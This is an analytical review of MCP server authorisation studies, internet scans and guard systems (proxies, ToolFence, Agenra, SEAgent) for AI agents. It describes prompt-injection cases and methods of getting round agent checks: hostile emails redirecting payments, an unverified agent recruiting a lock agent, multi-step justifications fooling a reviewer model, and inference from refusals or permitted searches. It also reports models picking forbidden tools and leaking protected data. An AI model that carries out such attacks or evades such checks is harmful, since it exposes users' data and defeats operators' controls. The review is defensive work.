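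In an accuracy test on a random sample of 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript, the analyser found 94.08% of the Python tools and all of the JavaScript and TypeScript tools. It detected authorisation with 92.3% recall and a 4.2% false-positive rate for Python, and 90.1% recall and a 4.8% false-positive rate for JavaScript and TypeScript.

Huang and colleagues don't define recall for this step. If it means the share of existing checks that the analyser found, about 99 of every 1,000 guarded JavaScript tools would look unguarded, and the study would overstate the problem somewhat. The study would understate the problem if recall instead means the share of missing checks found. Under either definition, recall doesn't measure how well the analyser judges whether an existing check applies to the right caller, which is harder.

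### 46.4% or 52.7%

The headline result is that 2,846 of the 6,137 servers, or 46.4%, were vulnerable. The study divides the unsafe ones into three classes. Adding up its rows for ten categories of server gives these totals:

| Class | How the server treats a call | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Checks authorisation on every call | 2,554 |
| AuthNone | Checks nothing | 1,279 |
| AuthCache | Checks once, stores the result and reuses it | 242 |
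| AuthRuntime | Checks while running, but relies on state in memory or applies its checks inconsistently | 1,639 |

The three unsafe classes add up to 3,160, not 2,846, and the whole table to 5,714, not 6,137. By these totals, 55% of the entries are unsafe. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the percentages they print beside the counts account for most of it.

The percentages in the developer tools row add up to 105.4%, so some servers must appear in more than one unsafe class. This makes sense if the analyser classified tools and the table counts servers. A server with one unguarded tool and another behind a cached check would then appear under both AuthNone and AuthCache.

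Dividing a count by its percentage gives the number of servers in that row. For developer tools, this is 1,712 / 0.48, or about 3,567. The rows total about 5,400 servers. Subtracting the 2,554 secure ones leaves about 2,846, which matches the headline count, so the other 314 unsafe entries are repeats.

The count of 2,846 looks sound, but the 46.4% rate is doubtful. Huang and colleagues divided by all 6,137 servers, including about 737 that the table leaves out. Among the servers they classified, the rate is 2,846 / 5,400, or 52.7%. Nine of the ten categories have a rate above 46.4%, which would be very odd if they used the same denominator as the headline figure. If the analyser failed on the missing 737 servers, 52.7% is the better estimate, but if it showed that they had nothing to protect, 46.4% is defensible.

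The classes also give a different impression from the study's summary, which states that most MCP servers rely on persistent authorisation. AuthCache, the clearest case of one caller's permission being reused for another, has only 242 servers, about 4% of those classified. Adding all of AuthRuntime brings the share to at most 35%. AuthRuntime is the vaguest class, since it covers both state in memory and checks that the server applies to only some calls. AuthNone is simpler to interpret because its servers don't check callers at all.

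### Does a server with one user need to identify its caller?

Many of the 2,846 servers may be safe in practice, because outsiders can't reach a server over stdio. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places such a server within the same trust boundary as the application that starts it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) excludes stdio servers from its internet survey.

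A hostile program already running under Dana's account can probably read the server's API key from her files, so a check inside the server would hardly slow it down. For a stdio server used by one application and one person, tying authorisation to the caller adds work but very little protection.

Huang and colleagues put local and remote servers behind the same proxy for the live tests, and their results don't show how many of the vulnerable ones normally run over stdio. The 2,846 vulnerable servers therefore have code that would offer too little protection if a second caller could reach them, but an unknown share of them will never have a second caller.

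However, a server meant for one user can easily become accessible to others. If its developer switches from stdio to HTTP and lets it listen on every network interface, anybody on the same office or café network may be able to call it. Hundreds of the 7,000 servers that Backslash Security analysed in June 2025 were exposed in this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a server called mac-bridge, apparently on somebody's personal laptop, that advertised a full command shell and access to the clipboard. OpenClaw's loopback had a similar problem on a single machine, because some of the programs using it weren't acting on the owner's behalf.

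A developer who adds HTTP to a local server should therefore add authentication in the same change. A server shared by several people must also keep each person's permissions separate. Huang and colleagues recommend creating a session when a client connects and binding that session to the token, the client's identity and the connection.

Their sample code compares a name supplied by the client with a stored one, so another program could pass the check by supplying the same name, unless the server has verified the name in some other way. The July 2026 revision of MCP has no protocol-level sessions, so servers that follow it need to establish who the caller is from each request.

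### Machines that answer over the internet

The stdio question doesn't arise in internet scans, which find only servers that strangers can reach. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports one such scan, which the security company Knostic carried out with Shodan. It is the source of the figure of 1,862 servers without authentication, but Goldberg's team found that many servers and checked only 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a credential.

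Three scans from 2026 give lower rates:

| Scan | Servers found | What needed no credential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 1,862 | Listing the tools | 119 of 119 checked (100%) |
| Censys, April | 12,520 | Listing the tools | 11,379 (91%) |
| Zhou and colleagues, May | 7,973 | Using the tool interface | 3,233 (41%) |
| Padilla, July | 464 | Calling a tool | 106 (23%) |

The rates differ partly because the scans counted different kinds of servers. Goldberg's team counted servers that answered an unauthenticated handshake, the opening exchange of a connection. This would have excluded servers that demanded a credential at that point, so a rate near 100% was almost guaranteed. Zhou and colleagues included such servers, finding 2,312 that used a fixed token or API key and 2,428 that used OAuth. Their rate would also have been 100% without those 4,740 servers.

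The tests also differ in strictness. Goldberg's team and Censys deliberately never called a tool, but a server may list its tools to anyone and still require a token to run them. Padilla counted servers that required no credential for the call itself, which is closer to what an attacker needs.

Padilla also reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, and later mistakenly calls this the rate of "unauthenticated" servers. Some of those servers used fixed tokens or API keys. Fixed tokens are usually weaker than OAuth, and Padilla found some that were predictable or even empty, but a server that requires a good token does authenticate its callers.

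Not every open server is dangerous. A weather service, for example, may need no login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database that exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Censys found about 90 services offering tools with names such as `run_command`. It also found a server that appeared to be full of production secrets but was probably a honeypot.

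Scans count running copies, whereas Huang and colleagues counted projects. In the Censys data, 43% of the services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other service, and one family of local civic servers accounted for 319 of them. If that family's developer had left out a check, a scan would count 319 unsafe servers and a study of source code would count one. Scans are therefore more useful for estimating how many machines are exposed, and source code studies for estimating how often developers make the mistake.

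The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. The Censys count rose from 12,520 to more than 21,000 in eight days, but Censys had begun collecting the data only on 24 April, so much of the rise probably came from Censys finding servers that were already online.

None of these four counts measures authorisation after login. A server that accepted any valid OAuth token for administrators' tools, as AI Engine did, would be counted as authenticated. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 OAuth servers more closely (coincidentally the same number as in Goldberg's sample) and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server.

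That result applies only to the servers Zhou and colleagues tested, not to all 2,428 OAuth servers. They tested only servers that let unknown clients register themselves, and they had to drop others that were duplicates, unreachable or behind a company's access controls. Flaws in client registration affected 96.6% of the servers they tested, but a server that doesn't let clients register themselves can't have those flaws. They examined how a client logs in and obtains a token, but not whether the server then limits which tools the token can use.

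### Project descriptions and official servers

The security company Astrix studied the credentials that servers use to access other services. It used a language model to read the README files (introductory descriptions) of 5,205 GitHub repositories. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 88% of servers required credentials, 53% used fixed API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

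These figures mostly concern the second hop, from the MCP server to the service behind it. They don't measure whether the server checks its own callers. A server could keep a fixed database password and still check every caller carefully, or use OAuth to reach GitHub and let anybody on the network use the connection. It would therefore be wrong to infer that 91.5% of servers lack authentication. (Fixed keys do make a missing check worse, because the permission the server lends out may never expire.)

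The sample is also smaller than the headline figure of 5,200 servers. Skverer found that about 30% of the downloaded repositories didn't contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The language model classified the credentials of another 26.4% as "unknown", and Skverer acknowledges that it did poorly on some of the questions. A README describes what the developer meant to build, so it can't show whether a check works.

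Akamai, which sells security and web-delivery services, reviewed the code of about 300 official MCP servers with an AI-supported tool. It describes vulnerabilities in three of them, which it presented at conferences in 2026:

- The server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, accepted calls over HTTP without authentication. It tried to restrict database queries but checked only that they began with `SELECT`.
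- One component of Alibaba's database server also let callers in without authentication, and could reveal the names and structure of tables. Alibaba declined to change it.
- The server for Apache Doris, another database, authenticated callers and validated their queries, but missed one argument, the database name, through which a caller could insert commands of their own.

The Doris server's flaw was in how it checked the arguments, which none of the internet rates above cover. The server would pass any survey that tested only whether it authenticated its callers.

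Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem, but it gives no overall rate and doesn't say how many other servers it found fault with, so three out of 300 doesn't mean that 1% of official servers are vulnerable. As with OpenClaw's 470 advisories, the number depends partly on what researchers looked for and chose to publish.

### A census with a much lower rate

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), the newest large study of source code, found a much lower rate. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in an August 2026 snapshot of MCP's official registry. A scanner searched the code for patterns that suggest unauthenticated network exposure: listening on every network interface, switching authentication off, or letting any website connect. It flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57% of those scanned.

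Kraishan then checked a sample of 42 of those findings by hand and judged 30 of them to be real. The corrected rate is

9.57% × 30/42 = 6.8%

Kraishan's 6.8% is compatible with Huang and colleagues' 46.4% because the two tools searched for different things. Kraishan's scanner searched for code that opens a server to the network, whereas MCPAuthChecker searched for missing or badly scoped checks. MCPAuthChecker would probably flag a stdio server that runs commands for any caller, while Kraishan's scanner probably wouldn't. The 6.8% is a better estimate of how many published servers are open to outsiders by design or default, although the scanner would miss a server whose operator opened it to outsiders when installing it.

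The correction matters even more for other faults. The same scanner flagged 1.06% of servers for letting callers inject commands, but only 7 of the 42 findings checked were real, which reduces the estimated rate to 0.18%. Kraishan argues that published rates aren't comparable unless researchers measure their tools' error rate for each kind of fault. Huang and colleagues measured error rates for parts of their analyser but didn't use them to correct their 46.4% figure.

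Commercial and open-source scanners can be far less discriminating, flagging so many servers that their warnings don't help somebody choose between them. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) reports a test of existing scanners from *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, 2026). The scanners flagged 96.89% of 64,611 servers as risky, and Chen judged these signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

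Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a server is secure. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code, though the most popular tenth did somewhat better than the rest. In Huang and colleagues' data, servers with more than 1,000 stars had the highest rate of vulnerability, at 65% (about 43 of 66). That group is small, so its exact rate is uncertain.

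Huang and colleagues also checked 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars for authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely, and found them in eight, about 9%. Developers of two of the eight said that others had already reported similar issues, and a third project had fixed the problem in its latest release. The gap between 65% and 9% suggests that many of the servers the analyser flags have a real weakness in their code but don't let a stranger take over the machine.

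## Systems that put one check in front of every tool

Many deployed servers don't check their callers, so in 2026 several teams built systems that check callers for them. They all put ordinary code between the model and its tools that allows or blocks each call. They differ in where the code sits and how much information about a call it uses. A check based only on the caller's role and the tool's name can stop an analytics agent from issuing refunds, but it can't verify that a refund goes to the right customer.

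### Telling the model or taking the tool away

The easiest alternative to a check is to write the rules into the model's instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with an MCP proxy. The test used 507 tools, each tagged with a category such as payments or analytics, and 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool from a category outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent refund.

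The proxy makes its decision in two stages. The agent presents a signed token that names its role, and a policy file lists the categories each role may use. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy returns only those in its permitted categories. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the category again, which stops a call to a tool whose name the model made up or found in a hostile email. These are the shares of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool:

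| Model | No instructions | Instructions listing the permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the proxy had removed the forbidden tools from the list. The figures in the middle column are harder to interpret, because Uppala required the models to choose a tool every time, so they couldn't decline. In a separate run, Uppala allowed the models to call nothing and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With instructions alone, Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. The 11.5% for Haiku therefore probably overstates how often it would break the rule in ordinary use. But an operator who relies on instructions has to find out how well each new model follows them, while the proxy's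 rule holds for any model.

Compared with instructions alone, the proxy raised the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. It never refused a permitted call, so the differences come from how the models reacted to a shorter list of tools. Producing the list took a median of 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

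Instructions also don't reliably stop a model from passing on data that it may see but not share. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave five models a made-up customer profile and a memo falsely claiming that protected details, such as age and income, had to go into a tool's arguments. The models included protected details in 66.7% of sessions under the weakest of four privacy policies and in 26.7% under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek models stopped disclosing protected details, but the three Claude models still disclosed some in 8 of 18 sessions. These rates are rough, since each policy was tested in only 30 sessions. Uppala's proxy would not have prevented these disclosures, because the agent was allowed to use the tool and the problem was in the arguments.

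### Permissions drawn from the user's request

ToolFence (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks a tool call's arguments as well. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but no emails, web pages or other outside text. It writes a set of permissions for that task. Each permission names a tool, limits how many times the agent may use it, and gives a rule for every argument. An argument's value must either match one in the request or come from a particular tool's output, unless the argument carries no authority, in which case it can have any value.

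Suppose Dana asks her agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. The permission is

send_money(recipient = BillPay, amount = 100), once

If a hostile email leads the agent to try to pay Mallory instead, the code refuses the call because the recipient doesn't match. It also refuses a second payment to BillPay, because the agent has used up the permission, and neither decision involves a model.

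Real tasks often need unforeseen steps. When the agent proposes one, another isolated model checks whether Dana's request requires it, and can add a permission for that call with those exact arguments. The agent must then propose the call again, and the code checks it like any other.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four sets of attacks. With Qwen3-max as the agent's model, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

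| Test | Kind of attack | No defence | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in emails, files and web pages | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB | Instructions in tool results or stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% |

When nobody was attacking the agent, its task completion rate fell by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, which also works from the user's request, took 81.7 seconds.

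Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed and found that the argument rules provide most of the protection, while the reviewer that adds permissions makes the system practical to use. On ASB, with a Llama model, removing the argument rules raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewer barely changed that rate, but it cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which is lower than with no defence.

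The reviewer is also a weak point. In the AgentLAB attacks, several records each supply part of a false justification, until the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job and the reviewer may approve it. ToolFence makes routine decisions without a model but still relies on one for unusual decisions, where an attacker has the most to gain.

Rules about where a value came from can also miss an attack if the attacker's value comes from the permitted source. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker has added a different ID to that message. CaMeL passed the attacker's ID to the right tool. ToolFence would probably do the same if its rule required only that the ID come from the message,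 because both IDs do.

### One call through a written policy

Agenra lets the application's developer set the rules instead of having a model derive them. Its check runs inside the application, where Python code passes each call to a small core written in Lean, a programming language that also lets developers prove that code has certain properties.

Suppose Dana wants her agent to send Alice the public part of a private report, once. In the policy that *Agenra* works through, the call goes like this:

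1. Before the agent starts, the application installs the rules for Dana's task. They name the six operations the agent may use.
2. The agent reads the report, runs a tool called `Sanitize` that keeps only approved fields, and gets Alice's address from the company directory. The application stores each result and gives the agent a handle for it.
3. The agent proposes `Send(body = s, recipient = a)`, where `s` and `a` are handles.
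4. The core retrieves the stored values. It checks that the body carries the label Public, that it came from `Sanitize`, that the recipient matches the directory's answer, and that both Dana's permissions and the application's own limit still allow one send.
5. If everything is in order, the core deducts the send from both limits. Python then calls the mail tool with the stored values.

The agent supplies handles to stored values instead of text, so it can't show the check the summary and then mail the full report. The developer can also require a person to approve the call, and the approval covers only those exact values. A failed send still uses up the permission, because the application may not know whether the message went out.

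| What the agent tries | Why the core refuses |
|---|---|
| Sends Alice the full report | Its label is Confidential |
| Sends the summary to another address | The directory didn't return that address |
| Sends the summary to Alice again | No sends remain |
| Sends Alice public text from another tool | The text didn't come from `Sanitize` |

The developers' original policy checked only that the body was public. When they replayed calls captured from live agents, it let through five messages with the wrong content, so they added the last of these rules. The new rule stopped all five but checked only the last tool to handle the text, so an agent could still run `Sanitize` on an attacker's document and send the result. A further rule about what goes into `Sanitize` closes that gap. Specialists needed three attempts to write the rules for six tools, so ordinary developers will probably need more.

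In the live trials, which used the original policy, an unguarded Qwen model sent the full report in 15 of 20 attacks and a Hermes model did so in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero. A simpler check that the developers wrote by hand did just as well, so these trials don't show that the language or the proofs gave extra protection. The attacks also reduced Qwen's completed deliveries to 5 of 20 and Hermes's to 10 of 20, with or without a check, so blocking harmful calls didn't get the agents back to their tasks. The overhead was small. A whole workflow of three to five calls, including the tools, took a median of 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, plus 22 milliseconds to set up each task.

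### When one agent asks another

In the ServiceNow attack, an agent that couldn't edit records recruited one that could. A check that covers only the second agent and its tool would allow the request. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which also checks the path the request took. It keeps a graph of each round of work, with an arrow from every agent, tool or database to whatever received information from it. Developers label the agents, tools and databases in advance. An agent's label records whether anyone has verified the agent, and a tool's label records, among other things, how sensitive its operation is and whether it may return text from outsiders.

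Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of rules. One rule refuses any tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears on the path to it. In the main example, a user installs a web-browsing agent from a third party. Its hidden instructions tell it to ask the house's lock agent to open the front door:

browsing agent (unverified) → lock agent (trusted) → UnlockDoor (high sensitivity)

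The lock agent is allowed to open the door, but the request started with an unverified agent, so SEAgent refuses.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero. On a separate set of harmless tasks for a single agent, it wrongly blocked two tasks, both because the agent had first looked something up on Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 74.7% on tasks that needed one tool and fell from 79.3% to 71.3% on those that needed two. Average times changed by less than three seconds.

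There is much less evidence about systems with several agents. The front-door attack is a single case study. Ji and colleagues measured task completion with up to nine agents, but without the labels and rules, so their test doesn't show how often the rules would block legitimate cooperation.

The rule about unverified agents would presumably not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because both agents came with the product. Another SEAgent rule, which blocks sensitive changes after an agent has read unfiltered text from outside, would have stopped it if somebody had labelled support tickets as outside text. But that would also have prevented the agent from doing most of its job, which is updating tickets it has just read.

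SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, the opposite of a fail-safe default. One of the published rules misspells `integrity` as `integrality`. The error is probably only in the published text, but in a running policy it could stop the rule from ever matching without anybody noticing.

### Checking what comes back

A permitted call can still return data that the agent should not see. An agent allowed to read a project's bug reports will also read any password that somebody pasted into one. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that checks both the request and the reply. It can refuse a call, hold it for a person's decision, or narrow a query before passing it on. It can then remove records, fields or pieces of text from the reply before the model sees them. The data's owner limits what any agent may do, and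 an agent's developer can tighten those limits but not loosen them.

The team works at Redpanda, a data company that runs a fuller version in production. The published results come from a simplified version, tested with four models on 71 tasks in simulated Jira and ServiceNow systems. The models had six written rules about handling data, both with and without the proxy. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The proxy reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%.

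The written rules alone mainly affected what the models repeated. They cut the share of answers containing protected values from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the rules. The model could still reveal that data if it is tricked later in the same conversation.

With the proxy, the agents completed 60.9% of tasks, down from 79.1%. Most of the fall probably comes from 12 of the 71 tasks, which asked for something the policy was meant to refuse or hold. With the proxy, the agents completed none of those 12 and about 73% of the other 59. The test can't show how much the proxy would obstruct everyday work, because only five tasks were supposed to pass through unchanged. The team didn't measure the delay the proxy adds.

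AWS sells a check like this for its AgentCore gateway. According to Millstone and colleagues, AgentCore Policy maps each tool behind the gateway to an action in Cedar, a language for authorisation rules, but doesn't selectively remove data from the records the tools return. A customer who wants to hide one field in a permitted record therefore has to do that in the tool or the database.

### A separate proxy or a check inside the program

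Every result above rests on the assumption that nothing can reach the tools by another route. Chinaei describes a monitor that also runs as a proxy, and states that complete mediation depends on the operator sending every call through the monitor, which the code can't guarantee.

An operator can make a forgotten route less dangerous by giving the credentials only to the proxy, as Redpanda's design does. If only the proxy has the database password, a program that bypasses it can't log in, and the forgotten route causes an error that somebody will report. This only works if the handlers hold no credentials of their own, so it wouldn't have protected nginx-ui, whose MCP tools ran in a process that could already write the configuration files.

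A proxy also runs separately from the agent, so it works with agents written in any language, and a fault in the agent's code can't easily alter the check. But it can read only messages, not the agent's memory. If a call contains Alice's address, the text alone doesn't show whether the agent got it from the directory or from a stranger's email. The proxy has to record earlier tool results and work out which of them the agent used.

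A check inside the application can follow each value from the tool that produced it, as Agenra does with handles. But other code in the same process may be able to bypass or change the check. *Agenra* states that its boundary doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. An in-process check suits an application whose tools all come from one team, but it would be a poor choice for a program like OpenClaw, where plugins from other people share the process, unless those plugins ran in separate processes.

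The systems also trust different people and information:

| System | Where the check runs | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy by Uppala | Separate proxy | The issuer of the agents' tokens, and the category on each tool |
| ToolFence, by Li and colleagues | Between the model and its tools | The user's request, and the reviewed list of tools |
| *Agenra* | Inside the application | The Python code around the core, and the declared effects of each tool |
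| SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues | Inside the agent system | The tools themselves, and the labels |
| Proxy by Millstone and colleagues | Separate proxy | The code that translates each call and reply into records and fields |

An attacker who can change what a system trusts can get past the check without breaking it. For example, someone who can retag a refund tool as analytics in Uppala's registry can give every analytics agent access to it.

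### What a refusal gives away

An agent can learn something from a refusal. Suppose hostile text makes Dana's agent ask for a colleague's disciplinary file. If the server answers "not permitted" when a file exists and "not found" when it doesn't, the agent learns whether the colleague has a file. It can then mention this in an ordinary email. A check that follows data from tool to tool won't catch this, because no part of the file left the server. Chinaei calls this causality laundering. An attacker who tried many names could learn a lot about what a company protects.

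Chinaei's monitor records each refusal and treats the agent's next call as if the refusal had influenced it. If that call would send something out, the monitor refuses it too. In three scenarios written for the test, including one with a leak of this kind, the monitor stopped every attack and took less than a millisecond per decision. A basic check of where values came from missed all three attacks.

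Many calls that follow a refusal are harmless, and Chinaei didn't measure how many of these the monitor would block. An attacker can also evade the rule by waiting a few steps before using the information. Read literally, the published procedure records the second refusal as well, so it would go on to refuse the third call and the fourth. A practical version would need a rule for when a refusal stops counting.

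Making refusals less informative is simpler. Redpanda's proxy gives the agent the same failure whatever the reason, and logs the reason for the administrator. A server can likewise give the same answer for records that don't exist and records the caller isn't allowed to see. If Uppala's proxy hides a tool from an agent, a call to that tool should get the same reply as a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

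A uniform answer prevents an honest agent from telling what went wrong. ToolFence instead returns its refusals to the agent, which can then look for a permitted way to finish the job. For most applications, the best compromise is probably to give the agent a short fixed message and the administrator the full reason. The uniform answer is worth the inconvenience when even the existence of a record is sensitive.

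Permitted calls can also reveal protected facts. In one of Redpanda's trials, the proxy hid the email field but still let the agent search on it. The agent counted the results of several searches and worked out which names and which kind of company appeared in the hidden addresses. Limits on repeated searches might prevent this, though Millstone and colleagues didn't test any. In four other trials, an agent correctly guessed a hidden address from the person's name and the organisation's usual format, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

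### One check is one point of failure

The most common objection to a central check is that every tool depends on it. If it wrongly approves a call, it may expose every tool, and if it stops running, no tool works.

The usual reply is that a small check is easier to test. Chinaei's enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python. Agenra has proofs that its core applies certain rules correctly, but they don't cover the code around the core, and the system still depends on Python running exactly the call that the core approved.

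Redpanda's tests give an example of a fault outside the check. In 116 trials, the simulated database couldn't interpret the agent's query after the proxy added the policy's restriction, and in 65 of those it fell back to a broader search. Leaving out all 116 trials hardly changes the overall result, but a real database with the same fault could have returned records that the policy excluded. The proxy should refuse a query unless it can confirm that the database will apply the restriction.

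A second, narrower check in the handler partly answers this objection. If the central check wrongly allows 1% of forbidden calls and the handler's check independently does the same, only 0.01% get past both. In practice the two checks will share some mistakes, particularly if the same developer wrote both and misunderstood a rule, so the benefit will be smaller. A call must run only if both checks allow it, because if the handler could approve a call that the central check had refused, forbidden calls could bypass the central check.

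To reduce outages, a company can run several copies of the check, as it would with a login service. If all of them fail, the tools should stop. That is annoying, and for a hospital or a power company it may be dangerous, so those organisations need a manual way to do urgent work without the agent.

### Knowing whose order it is

A central check often lacks information that the handler has. For example, when a customer's agent calls `refund(order = 5512)`, the check can confirm that customers may request refunds and that the argument is a valid number, but only the shop's database records who placed the order.

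The developer could have the check look this up. Redpanda's proxy can use outside information, and Agenra lets a policy rely on a designated lookup, such as the one for Alice's address. This is reasonable for a few important facts. But if the check has to know who owns every order, file and calendar entry, it becomes a second copy of the application and is hard to examine. Its information may also be out of date by the time the handler runs.

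Dividing the work between the central check and the tool's handler is usually better. The central check determines whether the caller may use the refund tool at all, up to what amount, and how often. The handler determines whether order 5512 belongs to the caller, and can do this in the same database transaction that issues the refund, so that ownership can't change in between. The handler's check is necessary because a caller can have the right role but no right to a particular record. A flaw in AI Engine let one site's administrators edit users on other sites, and a central check on their role would have let them through.

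This division works only if the handler can identify the caller. The proxy therefore has to pass on the user's identity in a form the handler can verify, such as a separate token for each user. It can't use one company-wide credential for every request.

### Rules that are wrong or too strict

A central check enforces its rules even when they are mistaken. Software can find rules that conflict or never apply, but Millstone and colleagues point out that it can't determine whether the owner of the data meant to allow something.

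Widening a permission can block an action that the policy used to allow. *Agenra* gives the example of a task that may delete two items, A and B, once each. The policy lists one deletion of B and then one deletion of A, and the check uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either item, expecting the policy to allow more. If the agent deletes A first, the check uses up the widened permission. The other permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B and the job fails. The agent can, however, delete A twice, which nobody intended.

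Agenra's developers wrote a tool that tests whether a revised policy still allows everything the old one did. On 51 revisions they wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept existing jobs working and none of the 30 that broke one. It doesn't test whether a revision is safe. For example, it approves raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two, because every existing job still works, even though the agent can now send her a second email.

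Good rules are harder to write when a tool's output isn't described, because anyone writing a policy that hides a field needs to know which fields the tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 tools, about 13%, had a description of their output. For the rest, somebody has to write the description and keep it up to date.

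Rules that are too strict create a different danger, because people who can't get their work done will ask for exceptions. Whenever SEAgent asks a user about a call, it offers "Always allow this pattern", and an impatient user can create a permanent exception with one click. People tire of reviewing calls, so sending every doubtful one to a person doesn't solve this. ToolFence's reviewing model is quicker and doesn't tire, but the AgentLAB results show that a patient attacker can sometimes get it to approve a call.

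An exception should therefore cover one task and expire when that task ends, as ToolFence's added permissions do. Developers should also keep a list of test calls that must succeed and a list of calls that the check must refuse, and run both whenever they change the policy. The first list would have revealed the failed deletion of B, and the second the extra deletion of A.
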